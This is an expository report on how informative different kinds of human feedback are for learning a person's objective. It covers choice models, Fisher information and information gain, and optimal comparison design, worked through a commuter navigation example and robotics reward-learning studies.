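# How much comparisons, rankings, ratings and demonstrations reveal about a person's objective

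## What does it mean for an answer to carry information about an objective?

A commuter wants a navigation system to learn which routes she likes. She could drive to work while the system records her route. She could also choose the better of two routes on a screen, rank several, or rate one from one to five. Each of these gives evidence about her objective, which is how she trades off considerations such as time, tolls, traffic and scenery. She has probably never written that trade-off down, and she might struggle to do so.

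Psychologists and statisticians have modelled paired judgments since the 1920s. Since about 2000, robotics and artificial intelligence researchers have studied reward learning, in which a machine infers a numerical objective (a reward function) from what people do or say and then acts on that objective. Developers of language models use the same idea when they show people two responses, ask which is better, and fit a model to the choices. Human time is scarce in all of these settings, so it matters which kind of response one asks for.

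The kinds of response are called elicitation formats. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. In a comparison, she says which of two options is better. In a ranking, she puts three or more options in order, and in a rating, she scores a single option on a fixed scale.

### A response as a noisy choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a response in any of these formats as a choice from a set of options, the choice set. They assume that the person tends to choose options of higher value but doesn't always choose the best one. For a comparison, the choice set is explicit and consists of the two routes on the screen. For a demonstration, nobody shows the commuter any options, so the choice set is implicit and consists of every route she could have driven. They also apply this account to switching a robot off, which they interpret as a choice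 between stopping the robot and letting it continue.

The usual formula for such a choice is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(c))

Here V(a) is the value of option a to the person, and the sum runs over every option c in the choice set. The rationality coefficient β expresses how strongly her choices depend on value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity she always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by considering a person who settles for "good enough". They fix how far her choices fall short of the best on average and assume as little else as possible about her. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

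Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes, the quiet road takes 26, and avoiding the motorway is worth w minutes to the commuter. The quiet road is then better by w − 6 minutes, and multiplying that difference by β gives the scaled gap, z. If w is 10 and β is 0.5 per minute, z is 2 and she picks the quiet road 88% of the time. If w is still 10 but β is only 0.1 per minute, z is 0.4 and she picks the quiet road 60% of the time.

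With two options, the Boltzmann rule reduces to P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and collect about two dozen separate derivations. One derivation uses Luce's choice axiom (1959), which holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If the axiom holds, the same formula applies to a choice between two routes and a choice among a thousand. Much of the theory comparing demonstrations with comparisons depends on this axiom, which is a strong assumption about people.

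The older alternative is the Thurstone model, in which each option produces a normally distributed impression and the person picks the option with the larger one. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula with separate noise for each option:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where μ is an option's average impression, σ the spread of that impression, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, applies a simpler version, with the noise in the difference set to one, to 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities in pairs. London came out at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561, on a scale where Stockholm is zero. The estimated probability of preferring London to Paris is therefore Φ(0.421), or 0.66.

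Hamilton and colleagues note that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models usually give very similar results, so the choice between them seldom matters in practice. They also report that the Thurstone model follows if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and the Bradley-Terry model if it is the strongest of them.

The choice set deserves more suspicion than the formula. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because the learner may guess it wrongly, and the resulting error can be large. If the city has 900 motorway routes of 20 minutes each and 100 quiet routes of 26, and w is 6, the commuter is indifferent between them. Under the Boltzmann rule, she drives every route equally often and takes a quiet one on 10% of mornings. An analyst who believes that the city has 500 routes of each kind, and who knows that β is 0.5, will conclude that avoiding the motorway is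 worth only 1.6 minutes to her. A comparison avoids this particular error because the learner knows which two options she was shown.

Researchers also differ over what a demonstrator chooses. Jeon and colleagues have her choose a whole route at once. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, have her choose one action at a time, as a driver does at each junction, because nobody can choose a complete route in advance when outcomes depend partly on chance.

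Rankings fit the account easily because the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Ratings fit less well because a score, unlike a route, has no value to the commuter. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several formats at once, uses an ordered logit model instead. In this model, a route's value plus some noise falls on a line that cutpoints divide into scores. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, and where a given person puts them also has to be learned.

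### Two measures of information

Fisher information measures how precisely a response determines an unknown number near its true value. It is the average of the negative second derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to that number. If the log-probability curves sharply, small changes in the number noticeably change what people answer. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain the practical meaning through the Cramér-Rao bound: no unbiased estimate can have a variance below one divided by the Fisher information.

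In the commuter's comparison, w is the unknown and p is her probability of choosing the quiet road. Differentiating the log-probability of either answer twice with respect to w gives −β²p(1 − p), so the Fisher information is β²p(1 − p). With w = 10 and β = 0.5, this is 0.25 × 0.105, or 0.026. One answer leaves a standard error of at least 6.2 minutes, which is too large to be useful. Information from independent answers adds up, so 38 answers lower the bound to about one minute. With β = 0.1, the same precision takes about 416 answers.

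Expected information gain starts from the asker's uncertainty instead of the true value. It is the entropy (the amount of uncertainty) before the response minus the entropy that will remain afterwards, on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts that Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 as a way to choose experiments.

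Suppose the navigation system assigns equal probability to w = 2 and w = 10 and none to any other value, which gives one bit of uncertainty. With β = 0.5, a commuter with w = 10 picks the quiet road 88% of the time, and one with w = 2 picks it 12% of the time. Either answer raises the probability of one value to 88%, which leaves an entropy of 0.527 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.527 = 0.473 bits.

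The same figure can be calculated by taking the asker's uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the asker knew the objective. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use this form because it accounts for how hard the question is for the person to answer. In their example, an autonomous car must learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better splits the range in half, so the car cannot predict the answer. But the owner cannot tell the two speeds apart, so almost all of that uncertainty would remain even if the car knew the owner's preferred speed, and the subtraction leaves almost nothing. Ranking questions by uncertainty about the answer alone can therefore give a different order from ranking them by information,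 which matters when choosing how hard a comparison should be.

### Why counting the possible answers misleads

A response with N possible values can carry at most log₂N bits. For the commuter in a city with 1,000 routes, the upper limits are as follows.

| Format | Response | Possible responses | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | drives one of 1,000 routes | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Comparison | picks one of two routes | 2 | 1 |
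| Ranking | orders three routes | 6 | 2.58 |
| Rating | scores one route from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.32 |

The last column does not rank the types of answer by how informative they are. A comparison can provide "at most 1 bit", as Bıyık and colleagues write, but their conclusion that it is much less informative than a demonstration does not follow from that limit. This report later describes experiments in which the order reverses.

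The city now has 500 motorway routes that take 20 minutes and 500 quiet routes that take 26, and the commuter drives to work. Her choice between the two kinds of road carries information about w, but her choice among the 500 routes of that kind does not, because they are all equally good to her. Under the Boltzmann rule, she is exactly as likely to take some quiet route as she was to pick the quiet road in the comparison, so the expected gain is 0.473 bits in both cases. The demonstration has ten times the capacity of the comparison, but details unrelated to her objective take up nearly all of it.

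Noise also wastes capacity. With β at 0.1, the commuter's comparison yields 0.028 bits instead of 0.473. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers the limiting case, where β is zero. If the person also has no habitual lean towards either option, her answer is as random as a fair coin flip. It has one bit of entropy, the maximum for two options, but carries no information about value. Similarly, the route of a driver who turns at random has almost ten bits of entropy and carries no information about value.

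Repeating a question also yields less new information. If the system asks the commuter to make the same comparison a second time, with β back at 0.5, the second answer adds only 0.21 bits, because it partly duplicates the information from the first.

An upper bound on the information in each answer can still show when there are too few answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the bound to show that choice data must contain at least as many bits about the true objective as the objective a machine learns from it. Learning a thousand bits about what somebody wants therefore takes at least a thousand comparisons. At the commuter's rate of 0.473 bits per comparison, it would take more than two thousand, even if no answer repeated information from another.

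### Informative about what?

So far there has been a single unknown, but real objectives have many, and a response can be very informative about one and useless for another. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. The robot does not know how its owner feels about walking on the rug, getting the rug dirty, or reaching the far side. The owner compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it. Her answer settles whether walking on the rug is good or bad, but it reveals nothing about how she feels about reaching the far side, because both paths end there. A demonstration in the same room gives information about all three unknowns, since the paths she could have taken include some that never arrive and some that graze the rug. What a response can reveal depends on how the options in the choice set differ.

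Some answer formats cannot reveal certain things about an objective at all. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers to every comparison while one likes all of the options and the other dislikes them all. Comparisons have no zero point separating liking from disliking, so anyone who needs to know whether the best route is worth taking must ask another kind of question or add assumptions.

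Xing measured a more extreme case in existing data from 25 people who made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the gap between the two bars' distances from the target was known for every pair. A single answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. It carried so little about the gap because, over the whole experiment, people were as likely to choose one bar as the other whether the gap was small or large. The time they took to answer carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, hundreds of times more than the answer did.

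Many answers to the same question do reveal something about size, through the proportion of people or occasions that favour each option. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what a learner could work out from unlimited data of each kind. They proved that, surprisingly, comparisons with Boltzmann noise determine more about the objective than comparisons without noise. If a commuter who never errs picks the quiet road, we learn that w is above 6, and repeating the question adds nothing unless the travel times change. But if she picks it 88% of the time, we can work out that w is 10, provided we know her β. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form, and there is little reason to expect that of real people. They also show that different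 objectives can produce the same best behaviour, in which case no number of flawless demonstrations can tell them apart.

### Noise, performing and judging

Using β as a single measure of how good a person's feedback is, as people often do, conflates noise in the answers, the ability to perform the task and the ability to judge a performance.

Noise is the variation that appears when the same person answers the same question twice, and collecting more answers averages it out. Capability is the ability to perform, which is separate from noise. Someone without a driving licence, for example, may have firm and consistent views about routes. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people guide an agent around a grid with deliberately slippery controls, which made good demonstrations hard to give. The same people chose almost optimally when they compared finished paths. β therefore describes a person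 using a particular format, and a value measured in one format may be badly wrong in another.

Skill does not guarantee that a demonstration shows what the person wants either. Bıyık and colleagues cite driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that copied such a driver would not drive the way she wants, even if she were competent and perfectly consistent.

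The ability to judge is the hardest of the three to see in the data. Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close", where the options are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where one is much better but the evidence is hard to find. A fluent answer with a subtle error is a typical hidden case. Both kinds produce split votes. For the commuter, a gap of 0.4 minutes at β = 0.5 and a gap of 4 minutes at β = 0.05 both give z = 0.2, so she picks the better route 55% of the time in either case. Repeating the question cannot separate the two cases, because her choices depend only on the product of β and the gap.

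People also differ widely in how well they judge. In the rotated-bar data, how steeply choices changed with the true gap, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Fisher information grows with the square of β, so when the bars are nearly tied, one answer from the best judge carries about as much information as 36 answers from the worst.

Poor judgment can also be consistent rather than random. Xing's model adds a fixed bias to the scaled gap to represent habits such as favouring the option that comes first or looks tidier. Suppose the commuter favours whichever route the screen shows in blue, and this adds 1 to z in favour of the quiet road. At β = 0.5, an analyst who ignores the bias will overstate w by two minutes. Repeating the question with the same colours would not reduce that error.

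## How hard should a comparison be, according to design theory?

Whoever asks for a comparison chooses the two options, and that choice sets the scaled gap z. The question gets harder as this gap narrows. Statisticians working on optimal design look for the questions that leave the least uncertainty after a given number of answers. In their results, the best level of difficulty depends on what the asker wants to learn about the person, since a near tie is ideal for learning some things and almost useless for learning others.

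### The values of separate items

Suppose the navigation system stores one number for each route, its value to the commuter, without trying to explain that value by travel time or scenery. A comparison then gives evidence about the gap between two stored values. The Fisher information about that gap is again β²p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that she picks the better route. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at an exact tie, 0.105 at z = 2 and 0.018 at z = 4, so one answer at a tie gives about as much information as fourteen at z = 4. Near a tie, a small change in the gap noticeably changes how often she picks each route. At z = 4 she already picks the better one 98% of the time, so widening the gap hardly changes her choices. According to Stanford's slides, examiners follow the same rule, because a test question is most informative about a pupil who has an even chance of getting it right.

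With many routes, the asker must also decide which pairs to show and how often. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) treats such a plan as a graph. Each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that the person will compare. The line's weight is the share of questions about that pair, multiplied by the pair's p(1 − p).

The Fisher information was a single number when w was the only unknown. Here it is a matrix with a row and a column for each item, if the items' values are measured in units that make β equal to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the line between two items, and each diagonal entry is the total weight of the lines that meet at one item. Comparisons determine only differences in value, so the analyst sets one item's value to zero and deletes its row and column.

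A D-optimal design is the plan that gives the remaining matrix the largest determinant. In large samples, this plan also gives the smallest joint confidence region for all the values. A spanning tree of the graph is a set of lines that connects all the items without forming a loop. By Kirchhoff's matrix tree theorem, multiplying the weights within each spanning tree and adding up the products gives the determinant.

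A design for comparing m items must estimate m − 1 unknown values, so it needs at least m − 1 distinct pairs. Statisticians call a design with exactly that many pairs saturated. *The semialgebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2021) proves that every saturated D-optimal design is a path, a single chain in which each item is compared with at most two others.

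The tree formula also explains why the chain runs in order of value. A saturated plan has only one spanning tree, so its determinant is a single product, and the best plan of this kind gives each pair it compares an equal share of the questions. The p(1 − p) terms should then be as large as possible, which means keeping the gaps small. If the plan compares A with C although B lies between them in value, removing that pair splits the items into two groups, one containing A and the other C. Comparing B with whichever of A or C is in the other group reconnects the two groups across a smaller gap. Repeating this until no pair skips over an item leaves a chain from the least valued item to the most valued.

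If three routes have scaled values of 0 (back road), 2 (ring road) and 4 (coast road), the path design compares the back road with the ring road in half of the questions and the ring road with the coast road in the other half. The commuter picks the better route 88% of the time in both pairs. Replacing one of these pairs with the back road against the coast road would require 2.4 times as many answers to reach the same determinant, and dividing the questions equally among all three pairs would require 1.3 times as many.

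The chain is even better for measuring the gap between the two extremes. A hundred direct comparisons of the back road with the coast road give a standard error of about 0.75 for that gap. Fifty comparisons of each with the ring road give about 0.62, and also measure the ring road's value. With the direct comparisons, there is a 16% chance that the commuter picks the coast road all hundred times. Cattelan points out that when one competitor wins every comparison, the standard Bradley-Terry and Thurstone estimates of its value are infinite, although statisticians have corrections that keep them finite.

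A path, which compares only neighbouring items, is optimal only if the items' values are far enough apart. Suppose there are three items, and p is the probability that the person picks the better item in a pair. Comparing the highest and lowest items as well brings no benefit as long as 1/[p(1 − p)] for that pair is at least the sum of the same quantity for the two neighbouring pairs. If the items are evenly spaced, this requires a scaled gap of at least 1.06 between neighbours, which means the person picks the better neighbour at least 74% of the time. If all three items have the same value, each pair should get a third of the questions.

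Röttger and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with more items. As they spread the values further apart, the best design used fewer pairs on average, and comparing every pair equally often became less efficient. In two real data sets, they found that the designs actually used were less efficient than comparing every pair equally often.

### The weight of an attribute

A list of stored values is no help with a route that the commuter has never compared. To predict her choice there, the system needs to know how much each attribute matters to her. Suppose two routes differ only in scenery, by x miles, and each scenic mile adds θ to the scaled gap, so that z = θx. (θ is the value of a scenic mile multiplied by β.) The Fisher information about θ is then

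x²p(1 − p) = z²p(1 − p)/θ².

This case differs from the previous one by the factor x². A small error in θ changes the predicted gap more when the routes differ more in scenery. Widening that difference increases x² but reduces p(1 − p). The two effects balance where z(2p − 1) = 2, which gives z = 2.40. At that gap, the commuter picks the better route 92% of the time.

If θ is 0.2 per mile, the most informative difference in scenery is 12 miles, and about 230 answers give a standard error of 10% of θ. If the routes differ by only 2.5 miles, z is 0.5 and she picks the better one 62% of the time. Each answer then gives about one seventh as much information, so the same precision takes about 1,700 answers. The asker doesn't have to hit 92% exactly, because any z between about 1.1 and 4.5, where she picks the better route between 75% and 99% of the time, gives at least half of the maximum information.

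The Thurstone model gives almost the same result. The information is proportional to z²φ(z)²/[Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))], where φ is the normal density and z is now in units of the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. It is largest at z = 1.57, where the person picks the better option 94% of the time. Since z is on a different scale in each model, the percentages are the figures to compare.

Transport researchers published the 92% result in the 1990s. They use stated preference surveys, in which travellers choose between hypothetical journeys, and the usual advice was to include many marginal choices because researchers thought these were the most informative. Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues, in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, instead minimised the variance of the estimated weights and arrived at choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. They got the same probabilities with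 two, three and four attributes, as long as the designer could vary the attributes freely.

They also gave an upper limit of √(0.439n) for the t statistic of any weight (the estimate divided by its standard error), where n is the number of answers. They had no formal proof, but one follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which implies that the squared t statistic cannot exceed the sum of z²p(1 − p) over all the questions. No question contributes more than 0.439 to that sum.

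Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, construct such a design for nine choices between a slow, cheap journey and a fast, expensive one, assuming weights of −0.1 per penny and −0.2 per minute. In the standard design, the fares differed by 15 to 40 pence and the times by 10 to 20 minutes. The t statistics were 1.32 for cost and 1.38 for time, against a limit of 1.99. A computer search then brought every pair to within one percentage point of 92% and raised the t statistics to 1.96 and 1.99. But it had to widen the fare differences to 104 to 193 pence and the time differences to 47 to 96 minutes, which Clark and Toner concede may be impractical.

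### The rate of exchange between attributes

In the same example, the t statistic for the value of a minute in pence rose from 3.7 to 12.9. This improvement came from the larger stakes, not from the 92% rule. Toner and colleagues list the undesirability of near ties among their main findings, but the rule is wrong for a ratio of two weights, such as the value of a minute. If each of the nine pairs had kept its new time difference but priced every minute at exactly two pence, all nine would have been ties, and the same formulas would have given a t statistic of about 23.

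A comparison reveals the most about a person's rate of exchange when the person is indifferent between the options. In the commuter's comparison, w is such a rate, so the answer is most informative about w when the quiet road is slower by exactly w minutes. If the unknown is the value of a scenic mile in minutes, the asker should pair a large difference in scenery with an opposing difference in time just large enough to offset it. Doubling both differences when the options are tied quadruples the information.

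Ties reveal nothing about how strongly either attribute counts relative to the person's noise, and nobody can construct an exact tie without already knowing the rate of exchange. Toner and colleagues distinguish surveys meant to estimate relative values from those meant to forecast behaviour, and the same distinction applies to the navigation system. It needs only the rates of exchange to pick the commuter's best route, but it also needs the size of the weights relative to her noise to predict how often she would choose a worse one.

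### Attributes with limited range

Designers cannot stretch every attribute without limit. In *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, Kanninen (2002) derived D-optimal designs that resemble standard ones except that a single attribute is used to adjust the choice probabilities. If each pair contrasts the other attributes at opposite ends of their ranges, in a balanced pattern, and the adjustable attribute sets the gap z, then the determinant for K unknown weights is proportional to z²[p(1 − p)]ᴷ. The best rate of agreement, p, is 92% for one weight, as before, but it falls to 82% for two, 74% for four and 67% for eight. The attributes at their limits cannot move any further apart, so the only way to learn more about their weights is to make p(1 − p) larger, which brings the best question closer to a tie as the number of these attributes grows.

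A habit of favouring one side of the screen has the same effect as an attribute with a fixed range. If the asker wants to estimate this lean along with one weight, the best plan is to put the better route on each side equally often and aim for 82% agreement, counting the lean as part of the gap. Toner and colleagues noticed that their 92% rule broke down in designs with a constant like this lean, and they left the question open.

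The Stanford slides reduce the subject to one principle, "measure where uncertainty is highest", and take this to mean a choice probability p near 0.5. The principle works for separate items and for rates of exchange. It leads to the wrong question for an attribute on which the asker can still widen the difference between the options, even though the same slides give the correct formula, which includes a factor for that difference.

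### Telling opposite types apart

Sometimes the asker wants to know what kind of person is answering and doesn't need a number. Half of all commuters, say, like scenery and the other half dislike it just as strongly. The system knows this but not which kind of commuter it has. If two routes differ only in scenery, a commuter of either kind picks the one she prefers with probability p. The expected information gain is one bit minus the entropy of her answer when her type is known:

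1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

The comparison yields 0.04 bits of information at z = 0.5, 0.59 bits at z = 2.4 and 0.87 bits at z = 4. The information keeps rising with z, so the asker should make the routes as different as possible.

Suppose the system keeps asking questions until it assigns at least 99% probability to one type. Each answer shifts the log-odds up or down by z. At z = 0.5, one side must lead by ten answers, which takes about 40 questions on average. At z = 2.4, a lead of two is enough, which takes two or three questions on average.

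Estimating a weight requires the commuter to make a few mistakes, because their frequency indicates the size of the gap. Mistakes don't help if the goal is only to learn which option the commuter prefers.

An easy question is useful for this purpose only if the two types would answer it differently. If one route is both faster and cheaper, nearly everyone picks it, so the choice doesn't show how much a person values scenery. Transport researchers avoid such pairs for this reason.

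### Slips that no gap removes

In the models so far, a person almost never makes a mistake when the gap is wide enough. Real people also misread the screen or press the wrong button, and psychologists call such errors lapses. Suppose that there is a 5% chance of error in each direction, however wide the gap:

p = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the same as assuming the commuter answers one question in ten by tossing a coin, so her answers can match her preferences at most 95% of the time.

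With lapses, the information about an attribute's weight becomes z²(p′)²/[p(1 − p)], where p′ is the slope of p with respect to z. Lapses lower the best gap from z = 2.40 to about 1.95, and the observed agreement at that gap from 92% to 84%. They also make every answer less informative, so even at the new best gap, the same precision takes 1.6 times as many answers. The table compares the aims at several levels of difficulty. The second column gives the rate of agreement without lapses, and the next three give information as a percentage of the most that any gap could provide for that aim.

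| Scaled gap z | Picks the better option | Gap between two items | Weight of an attribute | Weight, with 5% lapses | Opposite types (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 13% | 17% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 45% | 56% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 42% | 96% | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31% | 100% | 92% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 98% | 7% | 64% | 24% | 0.87 |

An asker who overlooks lapses and keeps to z = 2.4 loses only 8% of the available information. Lapses reduce the information from very easy questions much more. At z = 4, the commuter's rare mistakes would be a sensitive measure of the gap if she never lapsed. With lapses, most of her mistakes are slips of the finger, whose frequency hardly depends on the gap.

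Very easy questions also produce the largest bias if the analyst fits a model without lapses. At z = 4 she picks the better route 93% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.65 in the plain Bradley-Terry model, so the analyst would underestimate the weight by a third. At z = 2 the underestimate would be 16%.

The best difficulty for the other aims does not change. Comparing two evenly matched items is still the best way to measure the gap between them, although the comparison loses 19% of its information. Wider gaps still help tell opposite types apart, but no question can yield more than 0.71 bits.

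### Designing a question before knowing the answer

To choose a difference of 12 scenic miles, the asker must already believe that θ is 0.2, but θ is what they want to find out. Statisticians call such designs locally optimal, meaning that they are best only if the guess about θ is right. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Graßhoff and Schwabe, 2006) shows that the structure of the best design can change substantially with the person's preferences.

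A bad guess at the weight θ loses a moderate amount of information, and guessing too low loses more than guessing too high. If θ is 0.1, a difference of 12 miles gives z = 1.2 and 58% of the maximum information. If θ is 0.4, the same difference gives z = 4.8 and only 42%. It is therefore safer to guess too high, which leads to a smaller difference between the options. Toner and colleagues came to the same advice by testing their designs against a range of true weights.

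An asker who knows only a range for θ can choose the design that does best in the worst case. Graßhoff and Schwabe propose such designs, which they call maximin efficient. If θ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, a difference of 11 miles guarantees just over half of the information that the ideal question would provide. Lapses would be a reason to use a slightly smaller difference.

Others assign a probability to each possible weight and choose the design that performs best on average. Ferrini and Scarpa compared four kinds of design in simulations based on a real survey about rural landscapes. D-optimal designs did well, especially those that used an informative prior in this way. Such a prior usually comes from a pilot survey or an earlier study, so the cost of a good design includes the cost of collecting that earlier data.

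The asker can also revise the guess after each answer. In the method on Stanford's slides, the system keeps a current estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix Σ that describes its uncertainty about them. For every candidate pair, with attribute differences x, it calculates

log(1 + p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx)

and asks about the pair with the highest score. The term xᵀΣx is large if the options differ in ways that the system is still unsure about. After several questions about scenery, Σ shrinks in that direction and the system turns to tolls or traffic. The slides apply the same score to comparisons of language-model responses, with numbers from the model's last layer in place of miles and minutes.

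The difficulty this score favors changes as the system learns. If the current estimate of θ is zero, because the commuter is as likely to dislike scenery as to like it, then p is 0.5 for every pair and the score rises with the difference in scenery. The system therefore starts with the most contrasting routes it has, which is the right choice for finding out whether the commuter likes or dislikes scenery. Once the estimate moves away from zero, the score peaks at z = 2.40 and falls for wider gaps. However, the score overstates how informative the first questions are. It is computed as if the estimate of zero were correct, and for very different routes it can far exceed the one bit that an answer can carry.

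For separate items, an adaptive plan is more like a chess tournament. The Swiss system pairs players with similar scores so far, which produces close games without anyone knowing the players' strengths in advance. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen observe that pairing methods that use prior information are often ad hoc, and they treat pairing as a Bayesian optimal design problem.

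A cruder method needs no model of the person's weights. The asker tracks how often people agree and adjusts the steering attribute until the rate reaches its target, for example by adding scenic miles when agreement falls below 84%. This is one reason Kanninen considers that attribute the key to using optimal designs in practice.

Toner and colleagues tested their method on staff at the University of Leeds in the summer of 1996. Each person made nine choices between parking options that differed in permit price, time spent searching for a space and the walk to work. A standard design went to 121 people and the new design to 152. Under the assumed weights, the new design should have roughly doubled the t statistics for searching and walking and raised the one for cost by 48%. After correction for the different sample sizes, the actual improvements were 24% for searching, 47% for walking and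 4% for cost.

More surprisingly, the fitted weights from the new design were only about a third of the size of those from the standard design, which indicates noisier answers. Eight of the nine new pairs should have produced agreement of 90% to 93%. With the fitted weights, their predicted agreement ranges from 56% to about 90%, so some of the supposedly easy questions were nearly ties. Toner and colleagues suggest that the odd, unrounded numbers confused people, or that some options were too extreme for them to take seriously. Under either explanation, β depends on the questions, but the calculations behind the 92% rule hold it fixed.

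## Do easy questions work better with real people and real training data?

The Leeds parking survey suggested that people answer some questions more noisily than others. If so, a formula with a fixed β cannot determine how hard a comparison should be. Robotics researchers also had trouble with comparison difficulty, because a popular method for choosing comparisons automatically often showed users two robot movements that looked the same.

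### Why a robot might ask a pointless question

In this method, called volume removal, the robot starts with a weight for every objective the user might have, and the weights add up to one. After an answer, the robot multiplies each weight by the probability that somebody with that objective would have given that answer. The weights then add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Before each question, the robot looks for the options that it expects to remove the most volume.

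Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this rule gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are all identical. With K options, the expected volume removed is 1 − ΣP(q)², where P(q) is the robot's predicted probability that the user picks option q. This reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/K, when the robot predicts that all options are equally likely to be picked. That is always the case with identical options, because the user can only pick at random.

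In the navigation example, suppose the system gives equal weight to w = 2 and w = 10, with β at 0.5. It asks the commuter to choose between the motorway and a quiet road that takes six minutes longer, and she picks the quiet road. The weight on w = 10 falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and the weight on w = 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.06, which removes half of the total. If the system shows her the same road twice instead, each weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which also removes half. The difference appears only when the system rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives 0.88 for w = 10 and 0.12 for w = 2 after the first question, but 0.5 for each after the second.

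Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal, which ignores the user's uncertainty, with expected information gain, which favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give with confidence. The question that gives the commuter a real choice scores 0.473 bits, as before. The one that offers her the same road twice scores zero, because she is as unsure of her answer as the robot is.

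Volume removal had still worked in earlier robotics projects. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the true maximum, a question that shows the same movement twice, is hard to find. The search software usually found a local maximum instead, which could be a more useful question.

### Trials with simulated and real users

The team compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including a car driving near another vehicle and a robot tossing an object into baskets. They created 100 artificial users with random objectives and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks and received fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. But the artificial users answered according to the same choice formula that the robot assumed, so these runs test the criterion and reveal little about people.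 Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so most of the improvement in ease came from avoiding the questions with nearly tied options that volume removal favours.

The team then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people to watch a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base. In each experiment, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was easy to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that people said they could not tell apart, and it produced statistically significantly more of them than information gain did for driving and tossing.

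At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two new movements, each optimised for the objective the robot had learned with one of the methods. They preferred the movement from the information gain method (p < 0.05). This result matters more than the ease ratings, because an easy question is little use if the robot learns the wrong thing from the answer.

Still, the experiment compared easy, informative questions with hard, uninformative ones. The results give good reason to avoid pairs that people cannot tell apart, but they do not show whether an easy question works better than a harder, equally informative one. Participants also ranked the relevant features before they started. This was meant to make their answers more consistent, but few users of a household robot would do it.

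### Near ties and the cost of asking

Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" button so that users who cannot tell two options apart don't have to guess. If δ is the smallest difference the user perceives, the user picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − z)), picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ + z)), and otherwise presses the button.

With δ = 1, a commuter facing a gap of z = 2 picks the better route 73% of the time, picks the worse one 5% and presses the button 22%. Without the button, she picks the worse route 12% of the time. Adding the button raises the expected information about whether w is 2 or 10 from 0.47 to 0.52 bits, even though she sometimes declines to choose.

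In the simulations, the "about equal" button improved learning under both criteria. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning on three of the four tasks, so the benefit came not only from having fewer wrong answers but also from the evidence that two options have similar values. Under the information gain criterion, the button still helped when the robot did not know δ in advance.

Every question also takes the user's time. The team's stopping rule subtracts a penalty for asking from the expected information of each candidate question, and the robot stops asking when even the best candidate scores below zero. In this model, the rule only needs to look one question ahead. Answers partly duplicate one another, so on average a question yields no more information after other answers than it would now. If no question's expected information outweighs its penalty now, further questions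 can't make a series worth asking.

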